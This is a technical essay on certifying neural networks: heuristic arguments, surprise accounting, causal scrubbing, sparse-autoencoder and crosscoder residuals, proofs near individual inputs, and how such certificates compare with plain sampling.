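ARC's work on heuristic arguments starts from the assumption that a hybrid certificate tries to avoid. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, propose a default for reasoning about quantities that are too hard to calculate. If we know nothing about how X and Y are related, we estimate

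E[XY] ≈ E[X] · E[Y],

and revise the estimate if someone finds a connection.

Their main example concerns twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If we presume that "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, there should be about N/(ln N)² such pairs. But the two events are slightly related. For example, if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd and therefore more likely to be prime. Together, all the known corrections raise the estimate by about 30%.

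Other corrections can be much larger. The only primes that differ by 1 are 2 and 3, because one number in each such pair is even, yet the same reasoning predicts infinitely many such pairs with probability 1. As Christiano and colleagues explain, the probabilities in a heuristic argument cover chance but not the possibility that someone has overlooked a connection. The delta of a hybrid certificate doesn't have this problem, because the checker creates the randomness by sampling.

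It is easy to miss a connection that comes from a shared component. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a small logic circuit with three random input bits, in which two gates share an input. The circuit has a 25% chance of outputting 1, but treating the gates as independent gives 47%. Paths through a neural network can similarly share a weight matrix, which is why Gross worried about how to combine the paths.

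Christiano and colleagues wanted a program that would take any set of arguments about a quantity and return a best guess. They call it a heuristic estimator. They listed six properties it should have, such as respecting proofs and ignoring irrelevant arguments, and knew of no estimator that had them all. They also showed that even valid arguments can make an estimate worse. Suppose A, B and C are each either 1 or −1, and we estimate their sum as 0. A proof that A is 1 raises the estimate to 1, but if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1. Someone who chooses which arguments to present can usually mislead the estimator this way.

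### Surprise accounting

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* applies these ideas to neural networks. ARC considers provable guarantees unworkable for large networks in the long run, because it is hard to prove that structure is absent. It would instead assume no structure beyond what researchers have pointed out, and gain confidence by searching thoroughly for more. For the Max-of-4 model, this approach gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds.

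ARC measures how much an explanation leaves unexplained by counting surprise in bits. The total is the number of coincidences the explanation itself relies on, plus how unlikely the behaviour would still be given only the explanation. ARC compares the first part to the length of a proof and the second to the tightness of its bound.

ARC's example is a logic circuit with eight inputs that always outputs TRUE. The circuit has 256 possible input combinations and could have output TRUE or FALSE for each, so without an explanation the surprise is 256 bits. Each row of the table adds an observation to those above it.

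| Observation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR gate, which outputs TRUE three quarters of the time | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves of the circuit follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Each AND gate in one half matches an OR gate in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Together, the observations show that one half of the circuit is the negation of the other, so one of the two is always TRUE. The best explanation here is also a proof. For a function designed to scramble its input, the best available explanation might be that the output looks random.

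ARC suggests comparing the total surprise with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. Researchers could use a similar count to decide whether a residual needs more study. For instance, the noise in the main Max-of-4 model is about four standard deviations worse than random noise. That would count as roughly 15 bits of surprise if the random values follow a bell curve.

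Gross interprets heuristic arguments as combining a proof for the structured part of a network with sampling or a default assumption of randomness for the rest. ARC's interpretation differs on both parts. ARC wants a single estimator for the whole network, with no separate proof, and wants it to analyse the network's structure instead of sampling. One reason is that this analysis could reveal why a behaviour occurs. Another is speed on very rare events, since sampling would need about 2²⁵⁶ samples to tell a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹².

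In Gross's scheme, sampling the unexplained part gives a bound with a confidence level, while treating it as random gives an estimate that later discovery of structure in that part could overturn, even if everything about the structured part is proved.

### Causal scrubbing

Researchers can test whether a residual matters by swapping it between inputs. *Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI-safety organisation Redwood Research, generalised this swap into a test of explanations. An explanation of a network implies that certain internal values could come from a different input without changing the network's behaviour. Causal scrubbing makes these swaps at random and measures whether the behaviour stays the same. Redwood tried it on a small language model's ability to continue repeated sequences and on a model that checks whether brackets balance.

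One could apply the test to a residual r = f − g by keeping the surrogate's value for each input and adding the residual from another input. If accuracy falls, the residual carried information that the network was using. If accuracy stays the same, the link between the residual and its own input doesn't matter much on average. But the link could still matter on rare inputs, and the test gives no bound for the original network, whose residuals are not swapped.

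Gross told Filan that he wanted a measure that people couldn't satisfy with an empty explanation. Offering the whole network as its own explanation passes causal scrubbing perfectly. The explanation "it computes the maximum" also passes perfectly if the network never makes a mistake on Max-of-4, even though it leaves out how the network does this. Compact proofs avoid this problem by also counting the computation needed to check an explanation. Gross still thought that a probabilistic version of compact proofs would look a lot like causal scrubbing with that computation also counted.

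Random swaps rarely find the most harmful combination of errors, but a deliberate search can get closer to it. According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), Bushnaq and colleagues split much of a four-layer language model into 38,912 simple components. They trained the split so that, on any input, the model should keep working when any combination of the unimportant components is partly or fully removed. Using a 320-step search, they still found combinations that changed the output drastically.

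The intact model never removes its own components, so this result doesn't show that the intact model makes mistakes. But some of the harmful combinations that a proof must allow for really would break the model, which suggests that crude arithmetic isn't the only reason worst-case bounds are loose.

### Errors in sparse autoencoders

Most of the evidence about residuals in language models comes from sparse autoencoders, the single-layer counterpart of crosscoders. A sparse autoencoder approximates a network's activity at one point by adding up a few features from a large dictionary. The difference between the activity and the approximation is the residual, which researchers often call dark matter.

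Gurnee (2024) found that replacing the activity with the autoencoder's approximation raised the model's loss more than moving it the same distance in a random direction. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, report that this difference disappeared in later studies that instead moved the activity in the direction of the difference between two of the model's own activations. The autoencoder's errors therefore may not be unusually harmful, but simulating them with completely random noise would underestimate the damage.

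Engels and colleagues tested how well they could predict the errors from the original activations, using about 247,000 activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. A linear formula explained between 70% and 95% of the variation in error size for most autoencoders, though less in the first and last few layers. The whole error vector, including its direction, was harder to predict, and the best linear formula explained between 15% and 72% of its variation, depending on the autoencoder. Larger autoencoders also tended to make their biggest errors on the same tokens as smaller ones.

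Treating these errors as independent noise would therefore be a mistake, but their predictability could help a hybrid certificate. Researchers could add the linear formula to the surrogate, which would move some of the residual into the structured part. They could also predict which inputs will have large errors and sample those more heavily, correcting for the uneven sampling when computing the bound. No known certificate does either of these.

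The part of the error that the linear formula missed looked more like noise than the part it predicted did. When Engels and colleagues trained new autoencoders on the missed part, the autoencoders reconstructed it less well and learned less interpretable features. At a fixed level of sparsity, it also stayed about the same size in the middle layers however large the original dictionary was. It still raised the model's loss about as much as its size would suggest.

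Larger dictionaries alone may never remove the residual. For one layer of a Gemma 2 model, Engels and colleagues fitted the unexplained share of the variation as

0.186 + 2.708 · w^(−0.317),

where w is the number of features in the dictionary. By this formula, a dictionary of 16,000 features leaves about 31% unexplained, and one of a million leaves about 22%. The share never falls below 18.6%. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cautions that this floor is an extrapolation for one family of methods, so another method might still explain what is left.

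Later work suggests that at least part of the residual is useful structure. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compares general-purpose autoencoders with ones trained on clinical text. The specialised ones left smaller errors, and linear formulas predicted those errors less well. We would expect this if the general-purpose residual contained medical features that a better dictionary could capture. The result also means that the size of a residual depends on how well the surrogate suits the inputs.

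In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that many dense features, which are active on a large share of inputs, have a function in the model, although researchers might take them for a fault in training. This is only indirect evidence about residuals, because dense features are part of the autoencoder's approximation, not its error. But it is a reason not to call something noise just because it doesn't look like a neat, rarely used concept.

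The preliminary study *what is the functional role of sae errors* examines how Gemma 2 2B produces the right verb form after phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate". Removing the autoencoder errors disabled the circuit of features identified for this task, but restoring a few later features repaired it, so the errors may contain intermediate steps in computing those features. Errors taken from a sentence with the other verb form also pushed the model towards that form. This makes it less convincing that the circuit failed only because removing the errors produced activity unlike anything the network normally encounters.

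The same study shows how an average can hide a pattern in the failures. The researchers measured what share of the model's performance a circuit of about 1,000 nodes could reproduce. The average was 83% at first, but prompts on which the model's own confidence was low had distorted it. Without those prompts, it was 53%. The circuit worked well on about half of the remaining prompts and failed almost completely on the rest.

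*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* discusses an 18-layer language model in which 39% of the measured influence between parts of the network passed through error terms. A hybrid certificate can still bound errors like these by measuring their effect at the output. But there is little evidence that errors at different layers are independent.

### Making the errors behave randomly

Numerical analysts face a similar problem with rounding. A computer rounds the result of each operation, and the worst-case relative error in a sum of n positive numbers grows roughly as n · u, where u is the largest relative error of a single rounding. In *A New Approach to Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis*, Higham and Mary (2019) proved that if the rounding errors are independent and average zero, the growth is closer to √n · u with high probability. In a common 16-bit format, u is about 0.0005. For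 10,000 numbers, n · u is about 490%, which is useless as a bound, while √n · u is about 4.9%.

But the assumption can fail. Suppose a computer starts from zero and adds 1 ten thousand times in this format. The format can't represent 2,049, so 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048, and the total stays there. From then on, every error has the same sign, and the final answer is about 80% too low.

Stochastic rounding fixes this by rounding up or down at random, with probabilities that make the average exact. The next number after 2,048 in this format is 2,050, so adding 1 to 2,048 gives each of the two half the time. The final total is then typically within about 2% of 10,000. Each error averages zero whatever the earlier errors were, so the cross terms E[xᵢxⱼ] disappear even though the errors aren't independent (the size of each depends on the running total). *Stochastic Rounding and Its Probabilistic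 Backward Error Analysis* (Connolly, Higham and Mary, 2021) uses this property to prove a √n bound for stochastic rounding without assuming anything about the original rounding errors.

Adding random noise to a network could also limit the harm from its residual. Suppose we add Gaussian noise to the activity at one layer, where the surrogate's activity differs from the real network's by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation. If the surrogate with noise gives the right answer 99% of the time, the randomized-smoothing theorem implies that the real network with noise does so at least 98.7% of the time, however much hidden structure the residual contains.

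This calculation is only an illustration, and no known hybrid certificate works this way. The noise has to be large compared with the residual, which might make the network less accurate. As with other uses of smoothing, the guarantee covers only the noisy network.

### Training the noise away

Changing the weights could reduce the residual itself. Gross told Filan in 2025 that he was advising projects on fine-tuning networks to suppress noise until it became possible to prove things about them. There are no known published results from these projects. For noise that comes from useful parts of the network, he suggested replacing accidental arrangements with systematic ones. For example, a network could use directions chosen so that a short calculation bounds the overlap between any two, without comparing every pair.

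Gross didn't expect useful compact proofs about large models that nobody had trained to be more interpretable. He was more hopeful about very high-stakes uses, where people might think it worthwhile to change a model to fit a partial explanation. He knew of no fundamental obstacle to this, but thought it would take a lot of work.

The closest published results come from interpretability research, not proofs. In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) insert an autoencoder into a language model, so later layers receive only its approximation of the activations. They keep the autoencoder fixed and train small adjustments to the model's weights to bring its predictions closer to the original model's. In Gemma 2 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, this removed 30% to 55% of the extra loss the autoencoder caused.

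The benefit was larger with several autoencoders, whose errors compound. The adjustments lowered the loss from 3.55 to 2.45 with three inserted into Llama 3.1 8B, and from 7.83 to 2.78 with seven. These models had learned to work with errors that were very damaging at first, although the loss was still higher with seven than with three.

If people used the adjusted model with the autoencoders left in place, there would be no residual at those points, because the approximation would be the model's actual activity. A proof would still have to cover the layers in between, and Chen and colleagues didn't attempt one. The certificate would also apply only to the adjusted model, which has a somewhat higher loss than the original.

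Researchers can adjust the autoencoder instead of the model. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) finds that a small correction placed after an autoencoder achieves about 60% of the improvement from fine-tuning the autoencoder itself. Using both adds little, probably because they mostly repair the same part of the error.

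## Can the method reach natural language and images?

The Max-of-4 proofs rely on every list of four numbers being equally likely, so a formula gives the share of inputs in each case. For example, the largest number is 50 in 51⁴ − 50⁴ = 515,201 lists, or about 3.07% of the total. A proof that the model is right on all of them would add 3.07 percentage points to the accuracy bound without anyone having to check the lists one by one.

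No such formula exists for text or photographs, so nobody can calculate what share of English documents are about contract law, or what share of photographs show a cat in shadow. If we treated all strings of tokens or all grids of pixels as equally likely, nearly every input would be gibberish or static. Enumerating every text is also impossible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ texts of 1,000 tokens.

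Gross and colleagues write that their proofs extend easily to other input distributions. But these proofs weight each case by how common it is, and for natural data we would have to measure the weights, which we could do by sampling. Suppose a proof shows that a Max-of-4 model is right on a certain set of lists, and we want to know the model's accuracy on lists that people type in. We could collect 10,000 typed lists independently and count how many belong to the set, without running the model. If 9,300 do, Hoeffding's inequality gives an accuracy of at least 91.4% with 99% confidence. To do the same for language, we would need a proof that covers a common and easily recognised kind of text, and no known compact proof does.

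### A dataset and the population behind it

A certificate about text could apply either to a fixed dataset, such as a particular list of two million stories, or to the population it was drawn from, such as all the stories the same writers might have produced.

For a fixed dataset, the checker can number the documents and pick some with a random number generator. These draws are independent even if many documents are near copies or come from the same website. In the earlier example, 12 large residuals among 20,000 samples gave an upper limit of 0.114%. If the checker had drawn those samples from a list of 2.1 million stories, we could say with 99% confidence that at most about 2,400 stories on the list have large residuals.

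The list can be the same data used to train the network or find the surrogate. The samples are still fresh if the checker draws them after the surrogate is fixed, because nobody could have fitted the surrogate to that random selection. If the network has memorised the stories, the certificate will correctly show that it does well on them.

This would be misleading as a claim about new stories. Such a claim needs fresh documents drawn independently from the population, and the size of the dataset then limits what we can conclude. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has a test set of 10,000 images. Running a classifier on all of them gives its exact accuracy on the test set. But for new photographs from the same source, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 99% lower bound on accuracy that is about 1.5 percentage points below the test accuracy. A proof about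 the 10,000 test images can't remove this gap, because the uncertainty is about other photographs.

Someone also has to define the population, including how likely each input is. "All photographs of cats" doesn't specify a distribution. For web text, independence is doubtful because pages copy one another and a single site may supply thousands of documents. Tokens within a document have a similar problem. The population can also change after the sampling.

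TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, is an unusually clear case because larger language models wrote the stories. Someone with access to the same models and instructions could generate new ones for testing.

### Turning a crosscoder into a proof

*Interactions between crosscoder features* aims to prove that a model has low loss on its training dataset. Researchers wrote earlier compact proofs by hand, with a new argument for each task. A general procedure for turning crosscoders into proofs would work for any model with a crosscoder.

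A crosscoder consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder reads the network's activity at many layers and produces a single list, u, of feature strengths, most of which are zero. The decoder has a separate matrix for each layer, which it uses to reconstruct that layer's activity from u. Writing a_l for the activity after layer l on an input x,

u = σ(Σ_l E_l a_l + b), and a_l ≈ W_l u,

where E_l and W_l are the encoder and decoder matrices, b is a constant, and σ keeps only the strongest features. A sparse autoencoder does this for one layer at a time, so a proof that used several of them would also need an account of how the features in one layer produce those in the next. With a crosscoder, every layer shares the same list u.

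The proof stores a list u for every input in the dataset. A badly chosen u, like any mistaken explanation, only loosens the bound. The checker multiplies u by the last decoder matrix, W_N, to get the surrogate's final activity without running the layers in between. It can then compute the surrogate's loss. It also needs a limit on the distance between W_N u and the network's real final activity, a_N.

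The proof finds this limit one layer at a time. Let F_l be the function that layer l computes, and suppose that the reconstruction before this layer is within ε_(l−1) of the real activity. The proof introduces an intermediate point, F_l(W_(l−1) u), which is what the real layer would produce if it received the reconstruction as its input. Going by way of this point can't be shorter than going directly, so

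‖a_l − W_l u‖ ≤ ‖F_l(a_(l−1)) − F_l(W_(l−1) u)‖ + ‖F_l(W_(l−1) u) − W_l u‖.

The first distance on the right is at most K_l · ε_(l−1), where K_l is the limit on stretching introduced earlier, known as the layer's Lipschitz constant. The other distance is the feature transition error, T_l. It measures how far the real layer, starting from the crosscoder's reconstruction, ends up from the crosscoder's next reconstruction. T_l is therefore the new error in the recursion given earlier:

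ε_l = K_l · ε_(l−1) + T_l.

After two layers, for example, the limit is K₂K₁ε₀ + K₂T₁ + T₂, where ε₀ is the error in reconstructing the input itself.

Computing T_l separately for every input would mean running each layer on the whole dataset, which is as much work as brute force. The proof therefore tries to handle each feature separately. Let g_v(u_v) be an estimate of what feature v contributes to the layer's output, based only on its own strength u_v. Let w_v be the direction that the decoder gives this feature after the layer. Then

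T_l ≤ ‖F_l(W_(l−1) u) − Σ_v g_v(u_v)‖ + Σ_v ‖g_v(u_v) − u_v w_v‖.

The last sum contains the single-feature errors. Each depends on just one number, so approximations can be tabulated in advance and looked up for each input. The other term is the interaction error, the difference between the layer's output and the sum of the features' separate contributions. It exists because the layer is nonlinear, so the effect of one feature can depend on which others are active.

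### Measuring interactions between features

*Interactions between crosscoder features* works out the interaction error for MLP layers, the layers of neurons that alternate with attention in a transformer. At each neuron, the method picks out the dominant feature, which contributes most to the neuron's input, and treats the others as errors. If the dominant feature contributes a and the others add up to b, a ReLU neuron's output changes by at most

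|ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(a)| ≤ |b|.

The proof bounds |b| by adding up the absolute values of the other contributions. Suppose three features contribute 5, 0.6 and −0.5. The neuron outputs 5.1, while the dominant feature alone would give 5, so the real error is 0.1. The proof's bound is 1.1 because taking absolute values discards the signs. The same kind of loss made the shorter Max-of-4 proofs so loose.

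The interaction metric measures how much each pair of features adds to this error. When feature i is dominant at neuron k, the metric for another feature j is

I(i, j) = ‖output weights of k‖ · |contribution of j to k's input| / N,

where N is a typical size of the layer's activity, which makes different layers comparable. For example, one of the strongest interactions was between a feature for the word "loved" and one for "liked".

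Filan asked why looking at pairs should be enough, when three or five features might have a joint effect. Gross replied that larger groups give tighter bounds but longer proofs. Pairs are the simplest option that lets the proof account for which feature is strongest, and the metric shows where this isn't enough. Researchers could then use larger groups only in those places.

### Results on a small language model

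The main tests used TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. The crosscoder had 1,536 features and covered 17 points in the network. On average, the dominant feature accounted for only 30% of the total size of the contributions at a neuron, so the proof would have to treat the other 70% as error.

The researchers then trained new crosscoders with a penalty on the non-dominant contributions. The dominant feature's share rose to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error, and to 80% with about 20% more error. The language model stayed the same, so the new crosscoders were different descriptions of the same network. Crosscoders for the Pythia language models, which have 14 million to 1 billion parameters, showed a similar trade-off.

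A larger share of a neuron's input doesn't guarantee that the dominant feature accounts for most of the layer's effect on the model's performance. To test this, the researchers removed every other feature at each neuron and measured the loss recovered, which is how much of the damage from switching off the layer the reconstruction repairs. In the second layer, the dominant feature alone retained 63% of the loss recovered by the full reconstruction, compared with 10% for a crosscoder trained without the penalty.

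The 63% and 80% figures come from different crosscoders. The one behind the 80% figure used a penalty five times as strong, which halved the fidelity of the full reconstruction in the second layer. Fidelity also fell with depth, from above 0.9 in the first layer to 0.13 in the last. A crosscoder that recovers only 13% of the loss is a poor surrogate for that layer, even if the proof handles interactions perfectly.

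In some networks, interactions between features are part of the algorithm. The researchers also tried the penalty on a modular-addition network of the kind Yip and colleagues studied. Each of its neurons combines at least a sine and a cosine wave, and the reconstruction error rose sharply once the dominant feature's share passed 60%. A useful proof about such a neuron would have to cover at least two features together.

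The bounds are informative only within single MLP layers, and the researchers haven't finished the proof for attention. They split each attention score into parts that depend on the average activity at a position and parts that depend on the active features. The part that involves features on both sides is a sum over pairs of features, with coefficients that could be computed in advance. In one example, a single pair had a much larger coefficient than any other, so a short list of pairs might be enough. But they haven't worked out how to handle the information that attention copies between positions.

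The researchers also haven't treated layer normalisation, which rescales the activity at each position to a standard size. It divides by the spread of the activity, so when the spread is small, it can greatly stretch small differences and K_l may be very large. They suggest using networks trained to work without it.

### Which terms could be sampled

Gross told Filan that recording the network's activity on a whole dataset is extremely expensive, but that a "sampling-based probabilistic version" could make it cheaper. He didn't give details, but the recursion suggests how one might work. Since K_l is the same for every input, the recursion also holds for averages over the dataset:

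E[ε_l] ≤ K_l · E[ε_(l−1)] + E[T_l].

The checker could therefore estimate the average errors from randomly chosen documents. The table shows what a proof would still have to provide.

| Term | Can random documents bound it? | What still needs proof |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate's average loss | Yes | A ceiling on the loss |
| Reconstruction error at the input | Yes | A ceiling on the error |
| Single-feature errors | Yes | A ceiling on the errors |
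| Interaction errors | Yes | A ceiling on the errors |
| Lipschitz constants | No | The constants themselves |

The ceilings are the proved ranges that Hoeffding's inequality and the empirical Bernstein bound require. The Lipschitz constants need proof because each is a maximum over all pairs of inputs, and a finite sample can miss the pair that the layer stretches most.

However, measuring every T_l on a document takes about as much computation as running the whole network on it. Measuring only the final distance between a_N and W_N u is simpler, and the layer-by-layer proof is then needed only for a ceiling on that distance. The proof can't provide that ceiling yet, because it would need a limit for every layer, including attention and normalisation. For now, the accuracy bound is more practical because it needs no ceiling.

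The crosscoder also has a more basic limitation as a surrogate. Its encoder reads the network's activity at every layer, so computing u for a new document requires running the network first. For a fixed dataset, the prover can do this once and store the results. For the population, there are no stored results to check, so the surrogate's performance would have to be sampled too. In a Max-of-4 model, by contrast, the surrogate is a formula that applies to every possible input list. Some crosscoders predict later layers from earlier ones, which might reduce the problem, but no known compact proof uses them.

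### Proofs near individual photographs

Other researchers have proved properties of networks on real photographs and sentences, but only for small neighbourhoods around particular inputs. Hadad and colleagues look for circuits in image classifiers. In a CIFAR-10 network with 72 filters, which are small pattern detectors, they search for a subset of filters that can stand in for the whole network on three photographs of the same class. The circuit's score for the correct class must stay within 2 points of the full network's score, even if every pixel value changes by up to 0.015.

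To prove this, they join the network and the circuit into one larger network that feeds the same image to both. A verification program then bounds the difference between their scores over the whole neighbourhood. The search starts with all 72 filters and checks them one at a time, removing a filter if the program can prove that the limit still holds without it.

Hadad and colleagues compared these circuits with ones from a simpler search that checks only the three photographs. All of the proved circuits stayed within the limit throughout the neighbourhood, compared with only 46.5% of those from the simpler search. The proved circuits were slightly larger, averaging 19 filters instead of 16, and took about 50 minutes to find instead of a fraction of a second. The simpler search took no random samples from the neighbourhood, so this result doesn't show that a statistical bound would have failed.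 DeepPAC, described earlier, provides such a bound for similar neighbourhoods.

The circuits can also grow quickly as the neighbourhood expands. For a handwritten-digit classifier with 31 neurons, the proved circuits averaged about 16 neurons when pixel values could change by 0.01. At 0.05, they averaged about 29, so they barely simplified the network.

In hybrid-certificate terms, each circuit is a surrogate with a proved range for its residual, at least on the correct class's score. But these results don't bound accuracy over a dataset, because each circuit covers only three photographs and slight alterations of them, and a different set of photographs gets a different circuit. The search also uses only photographs that the network classifies correctly.

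As of December 2026, no published compact proof for a CIFAR-10 classifier is known. Such a proof would need one explanation that holds across many photographs and a way to bound accuracy with less work than running the classifier on each one. It would save little computation on the test set alone, because a small network can classify 10,000 images very quickly, but it could save more on a larger dataset.

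### Proofs near individual sentences

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, study language models, including GPT-2, and ask whether an attention head would still attend most to the same token if the vectors representing the input changed slightly. As with the Max-of-4 noise, the difficulty is keeping separate worst cases from adding up. One remedy uses the fact that a head's attention weights always sum to 1.

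For example, suppose a proof shows that three attention weights lie between 0.5 and 0.7, between 0.3 and 0.5, and between 0.2 and 0.4. Taken separately, these ranges allow the top two weights to tie at 0.5. But the weights must add up to 1, and so do the three lower limits, so the only possible weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first token always gets the most attention. Zhang and colleagues also represent the changes as polynomials, which preserves relationships between the quantities that determine the attention scores.

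In GPT-2's first layer, the method certified 70.2% of the cases tested, while a search for counterexamples found none in 72.7%. It therefore certified nearly every case that could have been true. In the second layer, the figures were 47.9% and 78.1%, so the bounds were already much looser. In the second layer of the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2, the method certified 41.1% of cases in a smaller neighbourhood and took about 45 minutes per input.

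The method can reveal differences between attention heads. An earlier study had identified two heads in GPT-2's first layer that attend to repeated words. Zhang and colleagues tested both on 60 sentences with a repeated name. In a very small neighbourhood, they certified the first head's attention every time, but the second's only 1.7% of the time. Part of this difference was visible without any proof, because the first head behaved as expected on all 60 original sentences and the second on only 36.

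These neighbourhoods contain infinitely many vectors, but almost none of them correspond to text. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a typical radius is 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token. Changing even one word would therefore move the input outside the neighbourhood, so each certificate covers a single real sentence. They also tested a region up to 3,500 times as wide, spanned by five paraphrases of a sentence. There they could certify only 43% to 57% of the cases for one head of BERT-tiny, a small model, although that head had passed every test in the small neighbourhood. Even this wider region contains few real sentences, since most mixtures of the five paraphrases' vectors don't correspond to any text.

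The results for deeper layers also combine proof with sampling, but they don't give a confidence level. The method replaces the earlier layers with a linear approximation and needs a limit on the resulting error. Zhang and colleagues estimate this limit from the largest value at 30 sampled points, then enlarge it by a safety factor. A search of 450 cases found no false certificate, but the maximum over 30 points doesn't bound the maximum over the whole neighbourhood. Even if all 30 points were uniformly random, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that at most 9.5% of the neighbourhood exceeds the largest value found.

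Zhang and colleagues have a fully proved limit they could use instead, but in tests on a small four-layer transformer it was at least 75 times as large as the sampled estimate.

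## What does the proof add to plain sampling?

To measure the residual at a network's output, a checker has to run the network on every sampled input, and each run already shows whether the answer is right. The checker could instead count the right answers and get an accuracy bound with the same kind of confidence level, without interpreting the network or proving anything about it.

### Counting right answers

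The longer versions of the Max-of-K task, with lists of five to twenty numbers, show how strong this objection is. At the speed Gross quoted for lists of four, brute force would take over an hour for lists of five and more than 100,000 years for lists of ten. Going from four numbers to twenty multiplies the cubic proof's arithmetic by about 25 and brute force's by more than 10²⁹. For lists of twenty, the cubic proof certified an accuracy of 88.4%.

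Gross and colleagues couldn't run the model on every list of twenty, so they used importance sampling to estimate its true accuracy at about 99.5%. This method draws some kinds of input more often than they really occur and gives them less weight to compensate.

An ordinary test can come almost as close. Suppose a model gets 19,900 of 20,000 random lists right in a test that takes about a second. The Clopper-Pearson limit puts its accuracy at 99.37% or more, with 99% confidence. Reducing delta from 1% to one in a billion lowers the bound only to 99.1%. The proof has no delta, but its bound is more than ten percentage points lower, and few people would accept that to remove a one-in-a-billion risk.

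A hybrid certificate gives no better accuracy bound than plain testing on the same samples. It counts only inputs where the surrogate's margin outweighs the residual, and the network is usually right on many others. In the worked example, the hybrid bound was 96.88%. If the network had got 20 of the same 20,000 inputs wrong, plain testing would have given a bound of 99.83%. Even if the proof covered every input, plain testing would give a bound at least as high, because any input the network got wrong would have a residual too large for the margin to outweigh, so the hybrid bound wouldn't count it either.

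Testing requires the correct answer for each input, while measuring the residual doesn't. A computer can usually find these answers by applying the formal definition of the correct answer that a proof about the surrogate's accuracy already needs. The difference would matter if experts had to supply the answers.

### Fewer samples for an average loss

A proof could still reduce the number of samples needed. Write F for the model's loss on an input and G for the surrogate's. If a proof supplies the surrogate's average loss, E[G], the checker only has to sample the difference:

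estimate of E[F] = E[G] + average of (F − G) over n samples.

The variance of this estimate is Var(F − G)/n, compared with Var(F)/n for plain testing. If G follows F closely, the difference varies little, and far fewer samples give the same precision. Statisticians call G a control variate. They often multiply it by a constant β, which a certificate would have to fix before the final sampling:

estimate of E[F] = average of F − β · (average of G − E[G]).

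With the best β, the variance is (1 − ρ²) · Var(F)/n, where ρ is the correlation between F and G. A correlation of 0.9 reduces the required number of samples about fivefold, and a correlation of 0.99 reduces it fiftyfold.

A certificate also needs a proved range for whatever it samples, and a wide range can cancel much of the gain. Suppose the model's log-loss lies between 0 and 15.4, the maximum in the earlier example of mixing in uniform guesses. Suppose also that its standard deviation is 2 and that of F − G is 0.1, so the variance of F − G is 400 times smaller. Without a proof about the residual, F − G could lie between −15.4 and 15.4, a range twice as wide. The table gives the empirical Bernstein allowance for 10,000 samples and 99% confidence.

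| What the checker samples | Width of the range | Allowance |
|---|---|---|
| The model's loss | 15.4 | 0.084 |
| F − G, with no proof about the residual | 30.8 | 0.041 |
| F − G, proved to lie between −1 and 1 | 2 | 0.006 |

The surrogate alone only halves the allowance. Adding the proof about the residual makes the allowance about fifteen times smaller than in plain testing. Plain testing would need about 1.4 million samples to get an allowance that small. This reduction is the best argument for using a hybrid certificate to bound an average loss, but it depends on a tight proof about the surrogate. If the proved limit on E[G] is too high by 0.1, the final bound is worse than plain testing's.

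Accuracy estimates benefit less. A surrogate that never makes a mistake always scores 1, so subtracting its score doesn't reduce the variance. The surrogate helps only if it makes the same mistakes as the model, but interpretability researchers more often try to explain how a network gets answers right.

The checker also doesn't need a proof to find E[G]. If a surrogate takes very little computation to run, the checker can estimate E[G] by running it on millions of inputs and use part of delta to cover the small remaining uncertainty. In the CELEUS tests, a smaller model with no proven properties cut the number of scored questions by more than half.

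### Measuring residuals without running the model

A checker can bound some residuals without running the model on any inputs. For the noise in the Max-of-4 attention table, it multiplies random vectors by the weight matrices. Each pass uses every weight in those matrices once, much like processing a single token, and about a dozen passes are enough. Testing a large model on 20,000 documents would take thousands of times as much computation.

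But the checker then has to prove how the residual affects the model's answers, and this step makes the accuracy bound much weaker. Those passes limit the spread of the noise to about 18, which is between the limits in the low-rank proof (5.67) and the quadratic proof (97). The accuracy bound would therefore probably be between the ones those proofs certified (67.5% and 31.6%, respectively), while testing would give a bound above 99%.

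A checker could also run only the first few layers and measure the residual there. This avoids computing the later layers, but it requires a proof of how those layers affect the error, and existing proofs of this kind work poorly in deep networks.

### Failures too rare to sample

A proof can cover cases that a random sample will almost never include. For example, only about one in 2 × 10¹⁵ possible lists of twenty numbers has no number above 10, so a computer testing a million random lists per second would find one about every 60 years. The cubic proof handles each possible largest number separately, and it can cover all the lists with no number above 10 by checking roughly 10,000 simpler ones.

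This example isn't decisive, because anyone who can describe a rare case can usually sample from it directly. A checker could draw 20,000 lists using only the numbers from 0 to 10 and count the mistakes. A proof is more valuable when the failures follow no known pattern, since nobody would know where to sample.

Only the fully proved cases benefit in this way. Where a hybrid certificate bounds the residual by sampling, the 3/n rule applies as it does to any other test.

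ARC wants to estimate the probability of rare failures from a network's weights. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes the hoped-for procedure, which would not require a sample in which the model fails. Researchers would monitor training to detect structure as the model acquires it, and convert this structure into advice for an estimation program. The program would combine the advice with a description of the inputs to estimate, for example, the probability of a catastrophic failure. Developers would then train the model to reduce this estimate.

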